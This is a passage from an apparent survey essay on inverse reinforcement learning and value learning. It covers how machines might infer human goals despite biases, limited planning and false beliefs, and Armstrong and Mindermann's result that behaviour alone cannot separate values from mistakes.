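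People watched animations of these mistakes and said at intervals what they thought the goal was. In one maze, a person used up a key and locked the red gem out of reach. Viewers recognised that the red gem was the goal as soon as the first door opened, while a noisily rational learner shifted its guess towards the yellow gem, the only one still obtainable. After seeing "paer", the same learner rated "reap" as more likely than "pear", because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from there. The full model's inferences matched the viewers' in both cases. Across all the animations, its correlation with their judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the word puzzle.

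Simpler models did as well or better on some mistakes. In the maze, a model that assumed only random slips was slightly better at interpreting them. In the word puzzle, the noisy rationality model did well even on bad plans, probably because the person had to undo only one or two moves, and such small errors look like noise. Modelling mistakes in more detail is most useful when a mistake lasts a long time or can't be undone, which is also when help matters most.

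Viewers inferred goals well without always seeing what had gone wrong. When asked, 81% noticed a mistake in the maze and 70% in the word puzzle, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. If people can infer a goal without identifying the error, a machine may not need to diagnose errors precisely to be useful.

These puzzles are easier than everyday life in one important respect, because the learner starts with a list of possible goals, either three gems or five words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the goals people pursue are endless and that many are steps towards others. A learner watching a smoker has no such list, and even if it had one, the wish to quit might not be on it.

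### Resource rationality

A value learner might have to model many errors besides hyperbolic discounting, short plans and misspelled words. If it leaves out an important bias, it may misread people as badly as a learner that models none. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention, instead of listing biases one by one. It traces seemingly unrelated errors to a common source. People form habits because planning every action takes time and thought, and they pass on false information because checking it takes attention. They overestimate the likelihood of extreme events because they consider only a small sample of the cases they could imagine, and including those with the most at stake helps them make better decisions.

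Suppose a customer compares three electricity tariffs out of twenty and picks the cheapest of the three. If looking at one more would save them $2 on average but they would pay $3 to avoid the effort, they are right to stop, even though a cheaper tariff is on the list. A learner that assumes they compared all twenty will infer that they like something else about the tariff they chose, whereas one that accounts for the effort of comparing will infer that they want cheap electricity and dislike comparing tariffs.

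Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer this to a list because the learner then has to consider only the errors that a mind with limited resources would make, and gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. They also find it a more respectful way to interpret people, because it looks for sense in what they do while allowing for mistakes.

Nobody directly observes how burdensome a person finds thinking. The customer may have chosen as they did because they find it very burdensome, but the choice fits little interest in money equally well. If the learner can assume any level of burden, it can explain almost any choice as the best that some limited mind could do. It needs other evidence, such as how long people take to decide or whether they compare more tariffs when the potential saving is larger.

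People may also use their limited thought badly. Someone might spend an hour choosing a restaurant and five minutes on a pension. A learner that assumes they divide their effort well will infer that they care more about dinner than retirement. This is the same mistake as treating behaviour as optimal, applied to thoughts instead of actions. Some shortfalls don't come from too little thought. A smoker who has tried to quit for ten years has thought about it plenty. Resource rationality therefore explains poor planning and inattention better than it explains weakness of will, and a learner would probably still need something like hyperbolic discounting to model the smoker.

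### The simplified concepts people plan with

Limited attention affects what people notice as well as how far they plan. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian knows what the lane is for might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle. More plausibly, the pedestrian has a simpler picture of the street, with only road and pavement.

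Rane and colleagues call such a picture a construal and have the learner infer it together with the reward. In their main example, a woman wants coffee and prefers a bakery in an enclosed courtyard to a fast-food restaurant outside. The only way into the courtyard is through an unlocked building, but she thinks of all the buildings as obstacles and goes to the restaurant. A learner that assumes she sees the way through will infer that she prefers fast food.

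They calculate a limit on how much worse a learner could do by ignoring construals. If γ is the weight given to a reward one step away and R is the largest reward, the gap in performance is at most

γR / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

where the mismatch measures how far the person's picture of what follows from an action differs from the truth. The multiplier of R times the mismatch is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 380 when γ is 0.95, so a small misunderstanding can matter a great deal in tasks that reward looking far ahead. The gap can also be much smaller than the limit.

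In the simulation, a person with the simplified picture moved through three grids. In one, they could reach their preferred goal by an ordinary route, but in the other two they settled for the alternative. The standard learner confidently but wrongly inferred that they preferred the alternative. The learner that also considered construals identified their preferred goal, as Evans and colleagues' learner did with the cafe.

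Rane and colleagues showed the same paths to 100 people, and 70% identified the preferred goal in this hard case, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. People seem good at reasoning about what others have noticed, but the instructions helped by telling them that some walkers might overlook the openings and that everyone would choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The researchers similarly helped the learner by telling it the one feature that a person might miss. They admit that real settings have countless features and that a simple model like theirs would not be enough.

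The idea still applies to many ordinary cases. People may fail to claim a benefit because they don't know they qualify for it. A government system that treated this as a lack of interest would stop offering the benefit to those who might need it most.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone can also choose badly because they don't yet know their own tastes. A person new to streaming films might try several genres before discovering they like thrillers best, and a recommender has to interpret those early choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what a machine can learn from such a person if it observes what they choose but not how much they enjoy it. What it can learn depends on how the person's choices stabilise.

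The person's average regret, meaning the reward they lose per choice by not always picking the best option, may shrink towards zero. In that case, the machine can find the best option by assuming it is whatever the person chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total loss over T choices is at most f(T), a machine that follows this rule loses at most f(T) + 1. When the person faces several kinds of situation, the machine can apply the rule to each separately, and it then loses at most f(T) plus the number of kinds of situation.

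But no method is guaranteed to find out how much this person values the other options. The proof uses someone who chooses thrillers every evening. They lose nothing if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, and they also lose nothing if they like all genres equally. The record is the same either way, so any guess will be far from at least one of the two possibilities, and the machine's total error grows with every evening. If the service runs out of thrillers, the machine has no basis for choosing what to suggest. People who are learning will often try other genres first, but the assumption about regret doesn't require them to, or require what they try to be informative.

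The machine can learn more if the person's choices remain noisy. In this version of the model, the person's estimates of what they like become accurate, but they keep choosing with the probabilities given by the Boltzmann formula. The machine can therefore infer how much more they like one option than another by counting how often they choose each. If the choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% westerns, and β is 1, thrillers are worth ln 2, or about 0.7, more than comedies, which are worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than westerns. Early explorations matter less as evenings accumulate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns fast enough, but the guarantee starts only once the person has tried every option, and it is weak for options they rarely choose. They conjecture further guarantees for this case.

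Both versions assume that people eventually get things right, apart from random noise. This is reasonable for film genres, where viewers find out within two hours whether they enjoyed their choice, but not for the donut buyer, who can foresee the outcome and still go in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model omits the limits on human reasoning, and they leave more realistic learners to future work.

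### Who designs the experience

What people learn about their tastes also depends on what others offer them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. After each experience, she compares her enjoyment with what she expected and revises her estimates the way a statistician fits a line to data. A firm or platform chooses which goods or features she encounters together.

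Suppose a viewer gets 3 units of enjoyment from the action in a film and 1 from the romance, but believes each gives her 2. A film with both gives her 4, as she expected, so she learns nothing about which part she enjoyed. A platform that offered her only such films could keep her mistaken indefinitely. A pure action film would give her 1 unit more than she expected, and she would begin to correct her estimate. Della Lena and colleagues prove that offering goods one at a time is the best way to help people learn, and that a provider who knows a consumer's errors can design bundles that stop her learning or make the errors worse.

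A provider can influence learning without knowing anyone's tastes. Repeating the most popular combinations slows learning as much as possible, because each new experience adds little to the old ones. Breaking up the usual combinations speeds it up. Recommenders are often biased towards popular items, so they may be slowing learning without anyone intending it.

A recommender that learned the viewer's values from her choices would find that she treats action and romance as equally good, and that her choices are perfectly stable. If it then recommended more films with both, it would prevent the experience that could show her belief is false. A model that allowed for false beliefs would not be enough to avoid this, because nothing in her behaviour would reveal that she had one. The recommender would have to offer her something different and see how she responded.

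The model hasn't been tested experimentally, and its main assumption is that people's tastes already exist to be discovered. Della Lena and colleagues argue that this kind of learning could explain some of the shifting valuations that psychologists attribute to constructed preferences. But a newcomer who comes to love Bach because the first record they heard was Bach hasn't made an error that better-designed listening would correct.

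### When raters misjudge the machine

People who compare outputs for RLHF can misjudge how capable the machine will be after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater comparing two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along a cliff, and in the other it goes the long way round. The short road is better for an excellent driver and much worse for a clumsy one, so the rater's answer depends on how well they expect the trained car to drive. If they overestimate its skill, their answer may teach a clumsy car to drive beside cliffs.

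The researchers therefore model each rater as judging an action by what would follow if the machine, as the rater imagines it, took over from there. They compare the rater's beliefs about the machine with the beliefs that would produce the best machine after training. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained machine loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, an error of 2 could lead to a loss of up to 20. The proof covers a simple case, in which raters compare single steps without noise and the machine follows every comparison.

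Dandekar and colleagues also trained simulated agents that took a fixed share of their steps at random in a small world with cliffs. At three of the four levels of randomness, agents did best when the simulated raters knew the correct level. When half the steps were random, for example, agents averaged −7.4 with these raters and −8.5 with raters who assumed perfect control. The exception was when 10% of steps were random, where agents scored 1.5 with raters who knew the correct level and 3.1 with raters who assumed perfect control.

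In one study, some raters first watched a video of a car driving well, some watched it drift between lanes and crash, and others saw no video. All of them then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident. The study is reasonable evidence that beliefs about a machine can affect ratings, but not that they distort them badly.

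A reward model that left out these beliefs would represent distrust of the car as a preference for slow driving, and would still favour slow driving after the car improved. The simplest remedy is to correct the beliefs instead of modelling them. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour during training. Developers can do this because they know more than raters about what the system can do, though not about what the raters value.

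### Language models as models of human choice

Every program described so far models only a few human weaknesses that a researcher chose. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about people and their mistakes, so it might already contain a fuller account of those weaknesses than anyone could write by hand. The best-known attempt to use this is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on 10.7 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments.

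*Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) reports that Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Centaur also did better than Llama and existing cognitive models on some tasks outside its training data. If this held for choices in ordinary life, value learning would have a general model of how people choose.

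Later tests suggest that it holds mainly for familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. On new participants in the old experiments, size hardly mattered, and a suitably trained model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur. On 18 unseen experiments, the larger models were clearly better. The best model without the extra training on human choices was a version of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. All fourteen models beat it on the old experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

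Oh and Gobet also tested whether such models ignore the task and merely continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices. They replaced the content of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. This removed about 76% of what the models had learned and left them performing below chance. So the models use the details of the experiment, at least in the kinds of experiment they were trained on.

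Centaur may predict people's behaviour without understanding them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says that Centaur's creators treat its match with human behaviour as a sign of a deeper match with human thought. Pirolli replies that the approach leads to a model of behaviour without cognition. More modestly, Oh and Gobet see these models as a way to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, and so how much a real theory could still improve.

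Pirolli's complaint matters in practice for value learning. To infer goals from choices by running such a model in reverse, a learner needs the probability of a choice given a goal, and a record of choices alone doesn't supply it. Psychology experiments are a promising source, because the experimenter often sets the goal, for example by paying participants for every point they score. Researchers can then compare what people did with what would have earned the most. But people may make different errors when scoring points than when deciding about cigarettes or pensions, and the results on unfamiliar experiments are a reason to doubt that a model would generalise from one to the other by itself.

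Oh and Gobet started from language models without the later training that turns them into assistants, citing a 2026 finding by Binz and colleagues that this training makes models behave less like people. Assistants may therefore simulate human error less accurately than the models they were trained from.

Another option is to have a language model suggest explanations and a separate program judge them. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, did this for a robot arm that learns household tasks from one to three demonstrations. A model that handles images and text proposes what the person might have intended, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A planning program scores each proposal by how sensible the demonstration would have been for that aim, and the model uses the scores to improve its proposals. With one demonstration,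 the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems that relied on such a model to plan directly. With three demonstrations, it was 28 points higher.

The method does not need a list of possible goals, a requirement that limited the earlier learners. But when it evaluates a demonstration, it uses Boltzmann noise to model both the person's choice of plan and how they carry it out. It can infer that someone wants the utensils in order of size, but it has no model of the mistake if they put the same spoon in the wrong place every time.

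## Whether behaviour alone can separate values from mistakes

The learners in the last section all began with assumptions about how people go wrong, and used behaviour to choose among them. A learner that could discover people's weaknesses for itself would be better, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own for this.

### Any values fit any behaviour

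The proof makes the learner's task as easy as possible by assuming that the learner knows the person's whole policy and what each action leads to. The learner can therefore predict what the person would do in every situation, and only has to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. To prove this, let π be any policy and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R.

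A complete record of a smoker's life therefore fits someone who values their health above everything, someone who wants lung disease and someone who cares about nothing. The learners in the last section avoided this problem because researchers had specified which planners were plausible. Without that information, a learner can't apply Bayes' rule, because the probability of the behaviour under a given reward function depends on which planners are likely.

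### Three explanations that fit anyone

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of planner and reward from any policy, and call them degenerate. Excluding the planner that ignores its input as a special case would therefore not be enough. Suppose someone has one decision to make after dinner, whether to smoke, and they smoke. The table compares the three pairs with a more sensible explanation.

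| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | What a machine would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing matters to this person |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | They want cigarettes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | They want to be kept from smoking |
| Tempted: gives in to cravings at close range | −1 | 1 | They want help to quit |

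All four predict that the person smokes. With more situations, the greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair reverses the sign of that reward, and its planner minimises the result.

Under the anti-greedy pair, every action is the opposite of what the person wants. This happens to fit a smoker who wants to quit, but if the same smoker eats when hungry and stops at red lights, it implies that they would rather starve and drive through.

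### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this would help by measuring simplicity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of something. They find that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest available.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy. A program that prints the pair therefore needs only one short extra instruction to print the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions also turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, the main instruction is to give an action a reward of 1 if the policy chooses it and 0 otherwise.

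Suppose the shortest program for everything a person would do has a million symbols, and each conversion adds at most 100. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 symbols, and every degenerate pair can be written in at most 1,000,100. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most 200 symbols longer than the simplest compatible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the right pair is more complicated. They point out that a reasonable account of human error contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of the error in each case. They also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate values from errors without finding one.

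The conjecture is plausible, but the argument has a gap. Any full description of behaviour has to include the difference between chocolate and wine, whether or not it calls that difference an error. If people's minds consisted of a set of values and a process that pursues them imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might be the pair the learner was looking for.

Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

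(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So if a pair fits the behaviour, the pair with both signs reversed fits it too, and takes at most a few more symbols to write. Even if a learner found the right values, there would be an almost equally simple explanation in which the person wants the exact opposite.

This depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the right pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. The lengths of programs in two languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but the translator can be any length. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign are short. This restriction seems fair, because the designer of the rigged language would already have to know the right pair.

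They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting only the planner's complexity or only the reward function's doesn't help either, because one member of each degenerate pair is trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a learner could still use the indifferent planner on weekdays and the greedy one at weekends.

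Physicists can answer a similar argument, that there are no laws and the initial state of the universe simply lists everything that will ever happen, by changing the conditions and seeing whether the predictions of their laws still hold. The learner in the theorem has no such tests left to run, because it is already given the person's behaviour in all situations. It therefore needs the right pair only to decide how to help, not to predict what the person would do.

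### How costly a wrong guess could be

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that doesn't know someone's values can't find a cautious policy that is acceptable whatever those values are. They use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about machines with unreliable reward signals. For any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret, the reward it loses by not following the best policy, is at least half the largest regret possible under any policy and any reward function.

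With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, from taking an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A machine that tosses a coin to choose between those two actions gets 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1. If it favours either action, its expected regret is higher when that action is the bad one. The lowest expected regret it can guarantee in this example is therefore 1, half the maximum.

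The bound covers the worst case among all reward functions, including absurd ones that reward starving. It doesn't imply that a machine with a sensible guess would probably do that badly.

### The ambiguity that remains with rational people

Researchers knew long before this theorem that behaviour doesn't fully determine rewards, even when people are rational. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to all of them leaves behaviour unchanged, and does no harm, because the ranking of options stays the same. A less obvious change is known as shaping. Kang sets out a result that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 for noisily rational people. Two reward functions lead to the same behaviour if, and only if, they differ by

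Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is the weight the person gives to a reward one step away. Φ can assign any number to each situation. Whatever the formula adds at one step, it takes away at the next, apart from an amount that depends only on where the person starts. The earlier example of a traveller who gains 900 for reaching a halfway point and loses 1,000 on the next leg is a case of shaping, with Φ equal to −1,000 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere.

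Economists remove this ambiguity by treating the reward for one action in each situation as known. In John Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, that action is replacement, because the cost of a new engine is part of the model. The other rewards can then be inferred from the behaviour. But the method assumes a noisily rational planner, so it can't detect mistakes like the smoker's.

Shaping is much less dangerous than the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. In the setting where the learner observed the person, the same behaviour is optimal under every shaped version of a reward function, whereas the reward functions in the greedy and anti-greedy pairs make opposite behaviour optimal. Researchers can also reduce the ambiguity from shaping by observing rational people in settings where actions have different consequences, but this doesn't help when the planner is unknown.

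Knowing someone's bias doesn't remove the older ambiguity either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much of it remains when people discount hyperbolically, as the donut buyer does. Earlier results covered only people who discount each further step into the future by the same proportion.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

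In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without proving a theorem. He described a machine that has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and that must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open.

He argues that if people only want such a machine to match an expert, an accurate model of the expert is enough. If they want it to do better, it needs a model of the expert's mistakes to determine which parts of the expert's behaviour to keep and which to discard. He therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". Researchers can't train the model of mistakes in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because a perfectly accurate model of the expert would reproduce the mistakes too.

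Christiano also doubts that there is always an answer. Evolution shaped human decisions, so the most principled account may be that the brain is optimising for reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by their values. He thinks cognitive science may show that the question was badly defined. The economists who deny that people contain an inner rational agent would agree.

He expects that describing all the ways people fall short would be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely, though he offers no proof. He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is roughly right. He doubts that the approach would work for designing a city or setting good policies, which are the sorts of task a machine serving the collective interest would take on.

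### What the theorem leaves open

A learner can't tell from observation alone what counts as a person's value and what counts as a mistake, so it needs an assumption about this, called a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that you can't derive what ought to be from what is. But the theorem doesn't show that reasonable normative assumptions are rare, complicated or controversial. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) complains that readers tend to misunderstand the result, and stresses that it is neither irrelevant nor a case for radical scepticism.

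Simple assumptions that few people would object to are enough to exclude the degenerate pairs. If people care about something, the reward function isn't zero. If they mostly don't do the worst thing available, the planner isn't anti-greedy. If they care about what happens to them and others, and not just about acting exactly as they do, the greedy pair is wrong.

The assumptions that matter most in practice are harder to agree on. A smoker who is content to smoke and one who gives in to temptation both care about outcomes and manage most of their lives well. None of the three assumptions distinguishes between them, so a learner needs a more specific one.

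### Assuming competence, or knowing some of the goals

The natural assumption that people are close to optimal excludes, on its own, only one of the three degenerate pairs. A person behaves optimally if they do exactly what the greedy pair rewards, or if every action is worth zero to them. The assumption has to be combined with others, for example that a person plans in the same way across many tasks.

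Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried such a combination in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They were worried about the effects of assuming the wrong bias. For example, a graduate student might start a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still miss the deadline. A learner that explains this by impatience may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that inference might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

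Instead of choosing a bias, they trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, and then searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour. They assumed that each person plans in the same way in similar settings, and compared two ways of supplying the missing information:

- The network first learned how the person plans from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.
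- The network began by imitating an optimal planner, and then adjusted its planning and its estimates of the rewards together on 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Shah and colleagues simulated optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners, as well as naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type had two versions, one of which also made random errors. The score was the percentage of the possible reward that a machine would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. Averages from their full results are below.

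| Method | No random errors | Random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimal behaviour | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Neural planner, assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Neural planner, learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Neural planner, learned from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning how people plan worked better overall than assuming either standard model. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, which reduced the reward it earned. For people who really were optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the network earned 86.9% after learning from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss outweighed the gain, and recommended an approach between learning everything and assuming a specific bias.

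The full results favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner did better only for people who made no random errors. It did very badly for some who did, earning less than 9% when they were otherwise optimal. An exact planner that allowed for random errors might have avoided this.

The experiment also illustrated the theorem. When the network learned planning and rewards together without the near-optimal start, it earned only 2.6% of the possible reward but was better at predicting behaviour. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start and 26% for the exact planner, which had recovered the rewards almost perfectly. All these figures are lower than they would otherwise be because several moves are often equally good. Choosing a method by its predictions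 would have meant choosing the one with the worst values.

Starting from known goals is a sound strategy where it is possible. Rawat and Rust give the example of chess, where the reward is known to be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A learner could compare a player's moves with the best ones available to find out what kinds of mistakes the player makes. But the player may make different mistakes when saving for a pension or deciding whether to smoke. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone also has to judge whether the player was trying to win or, for example, to let a child win.

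Later work mostly went back to planners that researchers write themselves, avoiding the drawbacks of a neural planner. One example is the limited search that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a year later to infer goals from failed plans. Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments, is closer to what Shah and colleagues had in mind, because the experimenters often knew the goal. These projects made modelling people more practical, but they still needed normative assumptions.

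### What people say about themselves and each other

A smoker who says "I wish I could stop" does not supply the missing information, because speaking is also behaviour and the theorem covers it too. The smoker might be a perfectly rational person who values both smoking and saying such things, perhaps to please their family. Armstrong extends the point to everything people have ever written. A machine could treat all of it like a dishonest politician's speech, as something done for effect rather than as information.

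The machine therefore has to assume that people are usually sincere and know something about themselves. It also needs assumptions to interpret regret. Regret the next morning is often a good sign of a mistake, but people also regret sensible decisions that turned out badly, such as not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a few assumptions like these are enough. People label some examples of biases and preferences. These examples contain little information themselves, but the machine uses them to work out roughly what the words mean. It can then learn much more about human values from psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias, allowing for lies and exaggeration.

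In his pessimistic scenario, values and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, has almost the same form as a taste. It is more like preferring one food to another than like hindsight bias or racial bias. The machine would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large mistakes elsewhere. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier whose training labels were wrong.

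People often agree about who is being irrational, which is some evidence for the optimistic view. The experiments with human judges found such agreement in simple cases. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Language models have probably learned some of these assumptions from human writing, since they can suggest sensible intentions behind what people do, as in the robot demonstrations.

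But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A machine that relied on such judgements would learn about the judges as well as the people they were judging. It would also need the most help in these disputed cases, since it is obvious without a theory of bias that a pedestrian hit by a car didn't want to be hit.

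In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If values affect both equally but many biases don't, differences between the two should reveal biases. For example, people discount the future less when they state a preference than when they act on one. The comparison could reduce the number of examples people need to label. But it would miss any bias that affects both equally, and a wish to look good could be mistaken for a value.

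### Using some values to explain others

People's values also support one another, so a learner can infer some values from others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Most people have never had the chance to show this preference through their behaviour, but anyone can infer it because people value their health and scorpions threaten it. He argues that human values look like a long, messy list only because researchers leave out these connections.

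His formula adds what an outcome is worth in itself to the difference it makes to other things the person values, according to their own beliefs. Suppose someone rates catching flu at −100 and believes that vaccination would cut their risk from 10% to 4%. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, it is worth

(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6

Vaccination is worth nothing to someone who is already immune. A learner that only observed a person getting vaccinated might infer that they enjoy injections, which would be the same error as inferring that Alice enjoys the vegetables she eats for her health.

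These connections can also expose mistakes. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. If the machine already knows that he hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably thought the can was tuna. The machine could also check whether a person's smoking fits with everything else they seem to want. Suppose they value the pleasure of smoking at 5 and serious illness at −100, and believe that smoking raises their risk of illness by one percentage point. Given that belief, smoking seems to be worth 5 − 1 = 4 to them. If the true increase is 30 points, it is worth 5 − 30 = −25, and they would be better off quitting by their own standards.

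De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of these numbers a machine should act on. The method also can't show that the enjoyment is worth 5. If it were worth 40, smoking would be a good choice even with correct beliefs. Other values can't determine how much the enjoyment is worth, because it is valuable in itself. The method also makes a normative assumption, that people's values fit together rationally.

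The assumption is still useful and fairly mild. It lets a learner use evidence from the rest of someone's life to interpret a single habit. If de Font-Reaulx is right that a few basic values generate most of the others, that also weakens one of Armstrong and Mindermann's reasons for thinking that the right explanation must be complicated. His case is mainly conceptual, though. He cites neuroscience research on how the brain calculates value, but doesn't test a learner of this kind.

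### Testing people and looking inside them

A machine could also do more than watch. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who learns which of several options is best by trying them, while a machine sees the choices but not their outcomes. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time and another 20%, but the user mistakes half of all bad meals for good ones. The user will choose exactly as someone who judges every meal correctly would if the restaurants were good 90% and 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on the choices alone can distinguish these two people better than guessing.

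The result is more hopeful for confirmation bias, in which people discount bad experiences more heavily the more confident they already are. If the machine arranges a long enough run of bad meals at the user's favourite restaurant, an unbiased user will stop going and a biased one will probably keep coming back. This test works only if the user was already confident enough in the restaurant, and it spoils several of their meals. It can also fail for someone who misreads outcomes at a fixed rate. Whether a machine could detect confirmation bias just by watching is still an open question.

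The test works because the researchers allow only two kinds of user. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since it covers a learner that already has the person's responses to any number of bad meals. Someone who keeps going back might value loyalty to the owner.

Another possibility is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice stays in the hand, and there are two explanations:

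- She wants Bob's money, and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win.
- She wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence that he will win.

Alice makes the same move in both cases, although her goals are opposite. If she were a computer program, a programmer could read the code and see whether she stays in when her estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that estimate. A brain has no labelled variables, so researchers would first have to work out which activity represents her estimate and which represents her hopes.

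## How a system could learn ideals that people do not live up to

If researchers could read Alice's brain well enough to tell which of her poker moves were mistakes, they would learn what she wanted, but not whether she would endorse it on reflection. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't. If a machine corrected Harriet's false beliefs and improved her planning, she would only get better at hurting her co-worker, because her cruel goal would stay the same.

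Harriet's wish is a second-order desire, and it suggests that she has an ideal of being kinder. It doesn't prove that she has one, because people can also be ashamed of desires that they later come to accept. Buss, in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, holds that someone with an ideal endorses a way of being and assumes that it is good. They might change their mind if they knew more, so a machine has to consider what they would conclude then as well as what they think now. Someone who endorsed cruelty, and would go on endorsing it however long they reflected, would not fall short of their own ideals by being cruel. A machine would need some other reason to refuse to help them, such as the interests of their victims.

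### What a better-informed self would want

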